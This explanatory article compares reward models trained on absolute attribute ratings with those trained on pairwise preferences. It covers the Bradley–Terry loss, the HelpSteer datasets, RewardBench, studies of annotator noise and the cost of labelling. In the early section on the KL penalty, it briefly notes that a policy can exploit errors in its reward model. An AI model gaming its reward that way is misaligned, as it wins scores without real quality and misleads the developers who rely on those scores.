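# Training reward models on absolute attribute ratings versus pairwise preferences

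## Reward models and the two kinds of human judgment they learn from

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, which estimates how good the response is. Developers use rewards to train a language model to give better answers, or to choose the best of several answers it has written. The reward model learns to score responses from examples that people have judged in one of two ways. In an absolute rating, an annotator scores one response on a fixed scale, such as 3 out of 4 for correctness. In a pairwise preference, an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The two forms require different annotator instructions and training methods, and developers have not settled on either.

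### Where a reward model sits in training

A language model is first trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. At that stage, it tends to continue a text instead of answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B before any further training. Asked to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model gave the name and then continued with John McCain, executive orders and a calendar entry for 2009.

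Developers first correct this by training the model on example answers. Good examples are slow and expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone or tact there is no single right answer to copy. People often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's textbook.

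Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on judgments of this sort. People judge a limited number of responses, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the language model then trains against the reward model. This last stage is a loop:

1. The language model, known in this setting as the policy, writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each response.
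3. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The updated policy then writes the next batch.

Suppose the policy writes four responses to one prompt and the reward model scores them 1.1, 0.7, 0.2 and −0.4, for an average of 0.4. An algorithm that compares each score with this average will make the first two responses more likely and the other two less likely.

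The loop needs far more scores than people could supply, which is why a model does the scoring. As Christiano, Leike and colleagues noted in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), direct human feedback is prohibitively expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. But a learned substitute for human judgment has errors, and a policy under strong pressure to raise its score can end up exploiting them. The usual training objective therefore includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model:

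$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response that the policy $\pi$ generates for it, $r(x,y)$ is the reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and responses. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the language model before reinforcement learning. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty.

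A reward model can also improve answers without any change to the language model. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses, the reward model scores them all, and the user receives the one with the highest score. With the four scores above, that is the response that scored 1.1. In a related method, rejection sampling, developers keep the top-scoring responses and fine-tune the language model on them.

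Developers do not need a reward model for tasks where a program can check the answer, such as many mathematics problems. They can train on the result of the check instead, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert describes this method as the newest part of post-training and places RLHF in a separate stage that deals largely with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify.

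### One pair of answers, labelled in both ways

An example from NVIDIA shows what the two kinds of label look like. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, gave their annotators a set of model cases to learn from. In one of them the prompt is a short passage about blue light, followed by a request to summarize it in two sentences. Answer A copies the first sentence of the passage and stops. Answer B has two sentences: one links blue light to eye damage, and the other explains that computer screens and televisions release more of it because they use liquid crystal displays. The guidelines rate each answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes:

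| Attribute | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0 | 4 |
| Correctness | 1 | 4 |
| Coherence | 4 | 4 |
| Complexity | 1 | 3 |
| Verbosity | 1 | 2 |

An annotator can fill in the table's column for answer A without seeing answer B, and HelpSteer's annotators rated each response independently. Answer A is perfectly coherent but useless because it leaves out nearly everything the summary should contain, and the table records its coherence and usefulness separately.

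For a comparison, the annotator reads both answers and gives one verdict on the pair. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) offered annotators six verdicts, from "Response 1 is much better" (recorded as −3) to "Response 2 is much better" (recorded as 3), with no option for a tie and a seventh option for pairs in which neither response was valid. Its guidelines reserve "much better" for significant differences, such as when one answer follows all the instructions and the other does not. By that rule, answer B is much better than answer A, so the label is 3 if the annotator saw A first. The label's sign shows which answer the annotator preferred, and its size shows how strongly.

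The HelpSteer example also has a third answer, which has the same ratings as answer B for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and differs only in its 2 for complexity. An annotator comparing the two under the 2024 instructions would still have to choose the better one.

### How a comparison becomes a score

A reward model has to return a score for a single response, but a comparison contains no scores, only a choice between two responses. Most developers connect the two with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a judge prefers one item to another:

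$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) \;=\; \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} \;=\; \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses to it, $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the judge prefers $y_1$, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of a response. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $e$ is about 2.718, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being preferred, and the higher-scoring response's probability rises towards 1 as the gap between the scores widens. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

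To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and replace its output layer, which would normally predict the next word, with a layer that produces a single number. That layer works from the model's internal representation of the end of the text, after the model has processed both the prompt and the response. Training then adjusts all the parameters, written $\theta$, to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. For one pair, the quantity to minimize is

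$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) \;=\; -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the response the annotator chose, $y_r$ is the response the annotator rejected, $r_\theta$ is the score under the current parameters, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. A model trained in this way is a Bradley–Terry reward model.

In the example of the two summaries, the model might score B at 1.2 and A at 0.2 partway through training. The gap is 1.0, so the model puts the probability that an annotator prefers B at $\sigma(1.0) \approx 0.73$. The annotator did prefer B, so the loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. If they were equal, the loss would be 0.69. The size of the correction also depends on the gap. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap has a magnitude of one minus the probability that the model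 gives to the annotator's choice, which is 0.27 with the original scores and 0.73 with the scores reversed.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the model scored the summaries 101.2 and 100.2, the loss would still be 0.31. An amount added to the score of every response to one prompt is called a prompt offset, and comparisons within that prompt do not reveal it. The basic loss also does not use preference strength, so a pair marked "slightly better" counts as much as a pair marked "much better".

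A regression reward model instead predicts the rating itself. For answer B, it should output 4 for helpfulness, and training penalizes the squared difference between its output and 4.

### How each kind of data came into use

In TAMER, one of the earliest systems of this kind, a person repeatedly scored the actions of a software agent in training, and a reward model learned from the scores. Comparisons became prominent in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used them to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked which clip showed the better behavior, or marked the two as equally good or impossible to compare. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which it is hard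 to write a reward function by hand.

The team chose comparisons over numerical scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and because they were equally useful for learning. The reward model was a Bradley–Terry model with some changes, including the assumption that a person answers at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better.

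OpenAI researchers applied the method to language models in 2019 and 2020, first to continue texts in a given style and then to summarize. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to general instructions and produced InstructGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps. They first fine-tuned a model on example answers to about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning on about 31,000 further prompts, with the reward model supplying the scores. In the team's evaluations, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter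 GPT-3.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT by the same methods, with slight differences in data collection, and other companies used them too. Anthropic published a dataset of more than 160,000 compared pairs in 2022, and Meta reported using over a million comparisons for Llama 2. Direct preference optimization, introduced in 2023, removed the need for a separate reward model by training the language model on the pairs themselves, but it depends just as much on comparison data.

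Ratings came back in 2023 through Open Assistant, an open project whose volunteers wrote and judged conversations to train a free chatbot. The volunteers ranked responses and also rated them on five-point scales for quality, creativity and humor. Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA used ratings of this kind in SteerLM, a method designed as an alternative to RLHF. A first model learns to predict attribute scores and labels a large set of responses with them. The language model then trains on the labelled responses and learns to write answers that match whatever scores the user requests, such as high correctness with low verbosity.

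Wang and colleagues collected HelpSteer, a dataset of 37,120 rated responses, because SteerLM models trained on the Open Assistant data sometimes gave answers that were inaccurate, incoherent, oversimplified or wordy. They also changed the model that predicts the attribute scores. The original SteerLM used a language model that wrote the scores out as text, while the new version computed them directly as numbers, which worked better. This was effectively a regression reward model. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) explicitly trained this kind of model as a reward model, using 21,362 newly rated responses, and used it for reinforcement learning as well as for SteerLM.

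HelpSteer2's annotators rated the two responses to each prompt and then compared them. NVIDIA initially withheld the comparisons because the team lacked the resources to test their value, but released them later in 2024 as HelpSteer2-Preference. Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier public dataset that had both kinds of label, each collected for its own purpose, for the same prompts and responses.

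### What RewardBench tests

Researchers usually report the quality of a reward model as a score on *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), a set of 2,985 prompts in four sections (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning). Each prompt has one response known to be better and one known to be worse. The result is the percentage of prompts for which the reward model gives the better response the higher score, and random guessing would get 50%.

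The original leaderboard had a fifth section of older test sets, weighted half as much as each of the others. NVIDIA's papers leave it out and report the plain average of the four main sections. Only the order within each pair counts, so a prompt offset doesn't affect the result.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to the original benchmark. Most of its prompts come with one correct response and three incorrect ones, which lowers the score from random guessing to 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original. The researchers also trained language models against various reward models and found that the highest benchmark score did not guarantee the best result. Performance could drop sharply when the reward model and the language model being trained came from different families of base model.

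## What ratings and comparisons measure, and how noisy each is

### What each judgment records

A rating from 0 to 4 has five possible values, so it can carry up to 2.3 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 5), while a choice between two responses carries at most one bit. Ratings of 4 and 1 also show that one response is far better than the other, whereas a choice alone shows only which one is better.

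This advantage depends on annotators using the scale in the same way. Some people rate generously and others harshly, and one person's standards can drift during a long job. A simple model of the rating that annotator $a$ gives to response $y$ is

$$s_a(y) = q(y) + b_a + \varepsilon$$

where $q(y)$ is the quality of the response, $b_a$ is the annotator's general leaning, and $\varepsilon$ is an error that changes from one judgment to the next. Suppose two responses have qualities of 2.6 and 2.2. A harsh annotator with a leaning of −1 rates the better response at about 1.6, and a generous annotator with a leaning of +1 rates the worse one at about 3.2, so the ratings put the pair in the wrong order. If one annotator judges both responses, the leaning cancels:

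$$s_a(y_1) - s_a(y_2) = q(y_1) - q(y_2) + \varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2$$

Comparisons also cancel slow drift and anything else the two responses share, including the prompt offset. Preference strengths restore some of the missing information about the size of the gap, but they bring back a scale that annotators may use differently, so one may choose "better" where another would choose "much better".

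### Errors and times in seven crowd-work tasks

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) measured the noise in both formats on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each of its seven experiments had 100 workers. A randomly chosen half of the tasks asked for numbers, and the other half presented the same questions in pairs and asked which had the larger answer.

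In five experiments, the questions had correct answers, such as the distance between two US cities or the number of misspelled words in a paragraph. In the other two, workers gave opinions about advertising taglines and the relevance of image-search results. To compare the formats, the team turned each worker's numbers into an order by comparing the answers to consecutive questions, and counted a tie as half an error. For the two opinion tasks, "error" means the share of answers on which workers contradicted each other.

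The team published the experiments again in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), with some different figures. The table gives the 2015 figures, and its times are medians for a whole task.

| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, ratings | Time, comparisons | Time, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age from a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
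| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Search relevance | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

In the 2014 version, comparisons had lower error than ratings in all seven tasks. The largest change was in the distance task, where the error for ratings fell from 46% in 2014 to 20% in 2015.

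Direct comparisons were usually more accurate than comparisons worked out from people's scores. This suggests that people don't compare two items by scoring each one in their heads and checking which score is higher, because then direct comparisons could not be more accurate. But the advantage was largest for circles and piano notes. Judging a chatbot's answer is more like judging taglines or search results. In the 2015 figures for those two tasks, ratings were ahead by only two points on one and comparisons by only four on the other.

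Workers finished the comparison version of every task faster, but they may have given fewer answers because the questions came in pairs. If the ten photographs in the age task were shown as five pairs, workers spent about 6 seconds on each comparison and 7 seconds on each age estimate.

### When comparisons give the better estimate

A comparison can be less noisy than a rating and still provide less information about quality, because it has only two outcomes. Shah and colleagues therefore asked which format estimates quality more accurately from the same number of judgments.

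One model assumes that each of $d$ items has a quality $w_i$ between $-B$ and $B$. A rating is $w_i$ plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. In a comparison, the worker prefers item $i$ to item $j$ when $w_i - w_j$ plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$ is above zero. This model of comparisons is the Thurstone model, which is similar to Bradley–Terry but uses the normal curve in place of the logistic function.

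With $n$ judgments spread evenly over the items or pairs, the best method for ratings has an average squared error of $\sigma_c^2\, d/n$ per item. For comparisons, the worst-case error of the best method lies between $b_\ell\,\sigma^2 d/n$ and $b_u\,\sigma^2 d/n$, where $b_\ell$ and $b_u$ depend only on $\sigma$ and $B$. The factor $d/n$ appears in every expression and drops out of the choice, which leaves the condition that Shah and colleagues stated in 2015:

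- Comparisons are better if $b_u\,\sigma^2 < \sigma_c^2$.
- Ratings are better if $b_\ell\,\sigma^2 > \sigma_c^2$.

The constants in the 2014 paper are $b_u = 5/\kappa^2$ and $b_\ell = 0.0008\,\kappa$, where $\kappa = \Phi(2B/\sigma)\,(1-\Phi(2B/\sigma))$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If qualities lie between −1 and 1 and the comparison error is $\sigma = 2$, then $\Phi(1) \approx 0.841$, $\kappa \approx 0.133$, $b_u \approx 281$ and $b_\ell \approx 0.0001$. The theorem then guarantees an advantage for comparisons only if the rating error $\sigma_c$ is above about 33, and for ratings only if it is below about 0.02. The error of any realistic rater on a scale two points wide falls between these values, where the theorem doesn't determine which method is better.

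Shah and colleagues left the exact boundary to future work. Lee and Courtade's *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons* later raised the lower bounds for models of this kind, which widens the range where ratings are provably better.

Under the model, when the items are nearly equal in quality and the judgments are many, each comparison is as informative as a direct numerical measurement of the gap with an error variance of $\pi\sigma^2/2$. If workers compare every pair equally often and there are many items, the squared error per item is about $(\pi/4)\,\sigma^2 d/n$. Comparisons therefore give the better estimate when $\sigma$ is below about $1.13\,\sigma_c$. Someone who compared by subtracting two mental scores would have an error of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_c$, or about $1.41\,\sigma_c$, and ratings would be better. For comparisons to be better, comparing directly must remove at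 least a fifth of that error. The requirement is stricter for items far apart in quality, because a predictable result gives little information about the size of the gap.

The team also estimated the true answers in three tasks, using five randomly chosen workers for each format and repeating the procedure 100 times. With answers rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the average squared errors were:

- Distance: 0.168 from comparisons and 0.330 from ratings.
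- Pitch: 0.444 from comparisons and 0.508 from ratings.
- Spelling: 0.358 from comparisons and 0.350 from ratings.

Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks. The distance result needs caution because the error was reported as 46% in 2014 but 20% in 2015. The order estimated from ratings was barely better than chance, which fits the 2014 figure much better.

Shah and colleagues advise anyone choosing between ratings and comparisons to try both on a few questions with known answers and measure the noise in each. Their theory requires the comparisons to link all the items, directly or through other items. Preference data for language models does not meet this requirement, because annotators compare responses only within a prompt.

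### Learning from distorted ratings

Annotators can also distort a scale in ways that more data does not average out. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies how such distortion affects a policy. A contextual bandit is a one-step form of reinforcement learning in which the learner is given a situation, chooses an action and receives a reward, much as a language model receives a prompt and produces a response.

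In this model, an annotator's average rating rises with the true reward, so average ratings keep the actions in the same order but change the gaps between them. The main example is an annotator whose average rating is the square of the true reward. Rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 then become average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04, and the gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.03. The learner averages the ratings for each action, subtracts a penalty that is larger for actions with few ratings, and picks the action with the highest result.

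With this annotator, the policy's shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks in the worst case no faster than $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of ratings. At that rate, halving the shortfall takes 16 times as much data. For preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry formula without distortion, the shortfall shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as much data. If the data cover only some of the actions, the rating-based policy may never reach the best reward, even with unlimited data, unless both the shape and the variance of the rating errors are known.

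The comparison so far gives distorted ratings to one learner and undistorted preferences to the other. Ji and colleagues then applied the same distortion to both, in a problem with two actions whose average ratings lie between 0 and 1. The numbers of ratings and preferences needed to find the better action satisfy

$$\frac{n_{\text{rate}}}{n_{\text{pref}}} < 0.25\,\sigma^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures the variance of the rating error. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, half the width of the scale, ratings need less than one-sixteenth as many samples. Preferences could need fewer only if the standard deviation were above 2.

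This result depends heavily on how much noise the model adds to comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, even the largest possible gap on a scale from 0 to 1 gives only a 73% chance that the annotator picks the better action. Real annotators are more reliable than that when one answer is plainly wrong. Ji and colleagues infer from the practical success of preference-based methods that human preferences probably contain less bias and noise than ratings. They did not measure bias or noise in any annotators.

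### Ratings and rankings in survey research

Survey researchers also had to choose between ratings and comparisons when they began to measure people's values. In 1980 the General Social Survey, a national survey of US adults, asked about 13 qualities that a child might have, such as honesty, obedience and curiosity. Some respondents picked the three most desirable and three least desirable qualities, then the most and least desirable of all. Others rated the importance of each quality on a five-point scale. *The measurement of values in surveys* (Alwin and Krosnick, 1985) found that the two methods gave similar results for the sample as a whole but different results for how individuals differed.

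*The Measurement of Values for Children*, a detailed report on the experiment, covers 973 parents. Average ratings and average rankings put the values in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.97. For individual parents, though, the rankings placed self-direction and conformity at opposite ends of one dimension, while the ratings of the two had a positive correlation of 0.68, probably because some parents rated nearly everything as important and others used a lower part of the scale. Education, income and other background facts explained 44% of the variation in the measure based on rankings and 27% in the one based on ratings.

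This does not settle which method is more valid. In a ranking, one quality can rise only if another falls, so the format creates some of the opposition between values. A parent who thinks that all 13 qualities matter a great deal cannot express that in a ranking. *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values* (Maio, Roese and colleagues, 1996) reported evidence that ratings were the more valid measure.

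Choosing the better of two items is quick, but ranking a long list can take longer than rating it because it requires many such choices. In the survey literature, the report on the 1980 experiment cites an earlier estimate that ranking a list of values takes three times as long as rating it.

Some surveys combine ratings with comparisons. In mail surveys about values, people who picked the most and least important values before rating the whole list spread their ratings out more than people who only rated. *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* (2025) recommends paired comparisons answered on a scale when items are so popular or unpopular that people would otherwise rate them all the same.

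### Ratings and comparisons of the same language model responses

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested both formats on language model responses. They collected about 5,200 instructions and had Alpaca-7B, a small open model, write five responses to each. Annotators either rated single responses from 1 to 7 or compared two responses, which they could call equal. Both groups received the same advice to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness.

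OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo supplied most of the labels. It compared each pair twice, once with the responses in each order, and the team recorded a tie if its choice changed. For human labels, 26 Mechanical Turk workers judged 500 of the same pairs. Thirteen workers rated the responses and the other 13 compared them, with four judgments for each item.

The team then converted the ratings into preferences, so that a 5 and a 4 became a preference for the first response and two 5s became a tie. The result differed from the direct comparison in 59.4% of the human cases and 58% of the GPT-3.5 cases. (The paper's introduction swaps the two figures.) Ties account for most of the disagreement:

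| Outcome for a pair | Humans | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats favor the same response | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Both formats give a tie | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Ratings tie, comparison picks a winner | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Ratings pick a winner, comparison ties | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| The formats favor opposite responses | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ratings and comparisons favored opposite responses in 14.2% of the human-annotated pairs. Among pairs for which both formats produced a winner, that share was about a third for humans and slightly higher for GPT-3.5.

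Some of this disagreement would occur even if the format stayed the same, because people who make the same kind of judgment also disagree. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's comparisons with the combined comparisons of three others, giving half credit when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. With the same scoring, the human ratings and comparisons in the table agree 63.1% of the time. The format may still have an effect, because combined labels should agree more often than a single person's label does, but the 59.4% figure alone makes that effect look much larger than it is.

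Ratings and comparisons disagreed more often when the two responses were close. The average gap in human ratings was 1.58 points when both formats favored the same response and 1.28 points when they favored different ones. Workers who compared the pairs were also more divided over those on which the formats disagreed.

Written explanations from a smaller group of annotators suggest that annotators pay attention to different things when rating than when comparing. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, with strict rules on length and wording. Neither of the two responses contained a blank. Annotators who compared them preferred the second by two to one, and one of them found the first boring by comparison. Those who rated the responses separately checked each against the rules, and gave the first a 4 and the second a 2.

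The feedback format also affected the evaluation of trained models. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each reward model then chose the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new instructions. People judged the chosen responses against those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003, using both ratings and comparisons. The figures below show how much each reward model raised Alpaca's win rate, in percentage points.

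| How people judged the responses | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| Ratings | +5.0 | +4.3 |

Each method of evaluation favored the reward model trained on the same kind of data. The effect was clear when people compared responses, but when they rated them, the difference was 0.7 points, which is too small to mean much by itself. The same pattern appeared with GPT-3.5 as the judge, and it persisted when the team converted the ratings into pairs and trained both reward models with the same loss. Part of the difference must therefore come from the labels, not the training method. Because GPT-3.5 supplied all the training labels, the experiment does not show whether human labels would have the same effect.

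### Why HelpSteer2 shows closer agreement

Wang and colleagues found a much closer match between ratings and preferences in HelpSteer2-Preference. The difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the direction and strength of the preference between them. Of the pairs labelled "much better", 93.4% had helpfulness ratings three or four points apart. Of those labelled "slightly better", 58% had ratings one point apart, the most common gap.

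The difference comes mainly from who gave the labels. In HelpSteer2, the same person rated both responses and chose between them, so that person's leanings affected both the ratings and the preference. Someone who has just given a 4 and a 2 is also likely to prefer the response with the 4. Bansal and colleagues collected ratings and comparisons from separate groups, so their figure includes ordinary differences between people.

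The two studies also calculated agreement differently. Wang and colleagues used a correlation, which gives the most weight to large gaps, the easiest to judge, and is barely affected by a pair with equal ratings and a slight preference. Bansal and colleagues counted every such pair as a full disagreement. Their pairs were probably harder to judge too, since one small model wrote all the responses and about 80% of them received ratings above the middle of the scale. Before calculating the correlation, Wang and colleagues removed outlying judgments and dropped about a tenth of the pairs because annotators disagreed too widely.

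The two studies' results are closer for pairs with equal ratings. Wang and colleagues found a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. In the data from Bansal and colleagues, comparisons produced a winner in 67% of the pairs that people had rated equally and 52% of the pairs that GPT-3.5 had rated equally. These results indicate that comparisons can separate many responses that tie on a five- or seven-point scale, though some of the preferences may reflect qualities other than helpfulness, and HelpSteer2 did not allow ties.

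Seeing two responses together may also change the ratings themselves. Bansal and colleagues collected another set of ratings on the same 1–7 scale, but showed annotators both responses before they rated each one. When converted into preferences, these ratings disagreed with the single-response ratings in 58% of 500 pairs. Repeating the original ratings would also have produced some disagreement, and the team did not measure how much. If the effect is real, HelpSteer2's ratings are already partly comparative, which would bring them closer to the preferences collected later.

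## Why human ratings are scarcer and cost more to collect

Most open datasets of human judgments contain only comparisons, and those with ratings are mostly smaller. Cost is one reason, but much of the cost of a dataset like HelpSteer2 comes from choices its makers could also have made when collecting comparisons.

### The main open datasets

The table below covers human-labelled datasets of general conversation that others may reuse. HH-RLHF is a set of pairwise comparisons that Anthropic published in 2022. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment, for which annotators in five countries picked the best of four responses. Arena 140K comes from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors send a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer.

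| Dataset | Human labels | Size | Annotators per item | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022) | Choice between two responses | 169,352 comparisons | 1 | MIT |
| Open Assistant (2023) | Rankings, plus ratings for quality, creativity and humor | Over 160,000 messages | Varies | Apache 2.0 |
| HelpSteer (2023) | Ratings on five attributes | 37,120 responses | 1 | CC-BY-4.0 |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | Ratings on five attributes | 21,362 responses | 3 to 5 | CC-BY-4.0 |
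| HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) | Choice between two responses, with strength | 9,125 pairs | 3 to 5 | CC-BY-4.0 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | Choice between two responses, with strength | 40,476 pairs | 3 to 5 | CC-BY-4.0 |
| Community Alignment (2025) | Choice of one response from four | 233,319 choices | At least 10 for 2,582 of the prompts | Open-source release |
| Arena 140K (2025) | Vote between two responses, ties allowed | About 140,000 votes | 1 | CC-BY-4.0 |

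The MIT, Apache 2.0 and CC-BY-4.0 licences allow commercial use. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* gives the size of the last dataset as 140,000, but Stanford AIMS Lab's catalogue page, *Arena 140K*, lists 128,287 comparisons.

HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 together contain about 58,000 rated responses, while the five comparison datasets contain nearly 600,000 judgments. Open Assistant has more rated text than either HelpSteer dataset, but its quality control was limited.

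The table leaves out AI-generated labels, which are plentiful in both formats. For example, GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback, and *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn survey answers into about 500,000 preference pairs.

Companies also hold large private collections of comparisons. Meta's million-plus comparisons for Llama 2 outnumber all the open ones in the table. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) mentions 2.4 million private preference pairs used to train the InternLM2-Reward series of reward models. For the reward model in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), annotators ranked the responses in 150,000 sets of three.

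### The labour behind HelpSteer2

About 200 annotators produced HelpSteer, with one person rating each response. HelpSteer2 has little more than half as many responses, but Wang and colleagues needed about 1,000 annotators, whom they hired through the data-labelling company Scale AI. Three people rated each response, and two more rated it if the first three disagreed widely about its helpfulness, for an average of 3.41 annotators per response.

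Each prompt has two responses, and each response received scores for five attributes. The number of scores per pair of responses is therefore

$$3.41 \times 2 \times 5 \approx 34$$

Each annotator gave ten scores across the two responses. If they had only compared the responses, each would have given one verdict, for an average of 3.41 verdicts per pair.

The finished dataset took more work than this, because Scale AI and the NVIDIA team discarded about half of all annotations. They kept three people's ratings for each response, or 30 scores per pair, so they must have collected about 60 scores for every pair in the final dataset. Keeping three ratings out of an average of 3.41 removed 12% of the annotations. The team also dropped about a tenth of the samples because annotators disagreed too much, which brought the total removed to about 21%. The rest of the loss presumably came from other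 quality checks. At least two people reviewed every annotation, and Scale AI removed the work of annotators it did not trust or who often disagreed with others.

Giving ten scores takes less than ten times as long as choosing between two responses, because both tasks require the same reading. In HelpSteer2, the average prompt has 713 characters and the average response has 1,493, so an annotator must read about 3,700 characters, or roughly 600 words, to rate or compare two responses. Any fact-checking also takes about the same time in both formats. After that, some of the scores probably take only seconds. For instance, helpfulness and correctness ratings correlate at 0.94, so an annotator who has decided on one has nearly decided on the other.

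Wang and colleagues paid for several annotators because their early tests suggested that agreement between annotators was crucial for training. Their results are consistent with this. Llama 3 70B scored 66.1% on RewardBench when trained as a reward model on HelpSteer, and 88.8% when trained on HelpSteer2. The improvement can't be attributed to the extra annotators alone, because HelpSteer2's responses also came from stronger and more varied models.

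### Comparisons that people make anyway

Developers can collect some comparisons without paying annotators. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote while trying out models for their own purposes, and the site reveals the models' names after each vote. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) reported about 53,000 votes from 19,000 internet addresses in the first three months. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, in *Chatbot Arena*, later counted more than 1.5 million votes.

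A visitor can vote for the better of two responses without instructions, but would have to read definitions of each level before rating correctness from 0 to 4. Some products collect a simple absolute rating through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but these have only two levels, and users decide for themselves what deserves a thumbs-up.

Free votes have weaknesses too. Only one person judges each pair, and researchers cannot treat every vote as an independent opinion, because about 30% of the votes in LMArena's data follow an earlier vote in the same conversation. One conversation contained 118 votes.

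Other comparisons come from people who never saw a language model's answer. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which contains 385,000 preferences from 18 Reddit forums. Its makers looked for pairs of comments under the same post where the later comment had the higher score, and labelled that comment as preferred. The timing matters because an older comment has had longer to collect votes and might score higher for that reason alone.

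Reddit scores would make poor absolute ratings because a comment with 500 points in a busy forum may be no better than one with 20 points in a quiet forum. Comparing comments under the same post removes most of this difference in traffic.

### Why comparisons cannot become ratings

Researchers can turn ratings into preferences by treating the higher-rated response as the better one. Wang and colleagues did this with HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings to train a model by direct preference optimization, but dropping pairs with equal ratings left 7,221 of about 10,150 training pairs. The converted labels may also be less useful than preferences that annotators gave directly. In early experiments for HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues got comparatively poor results from Bradley–Terry reward models trained on converted ratings.

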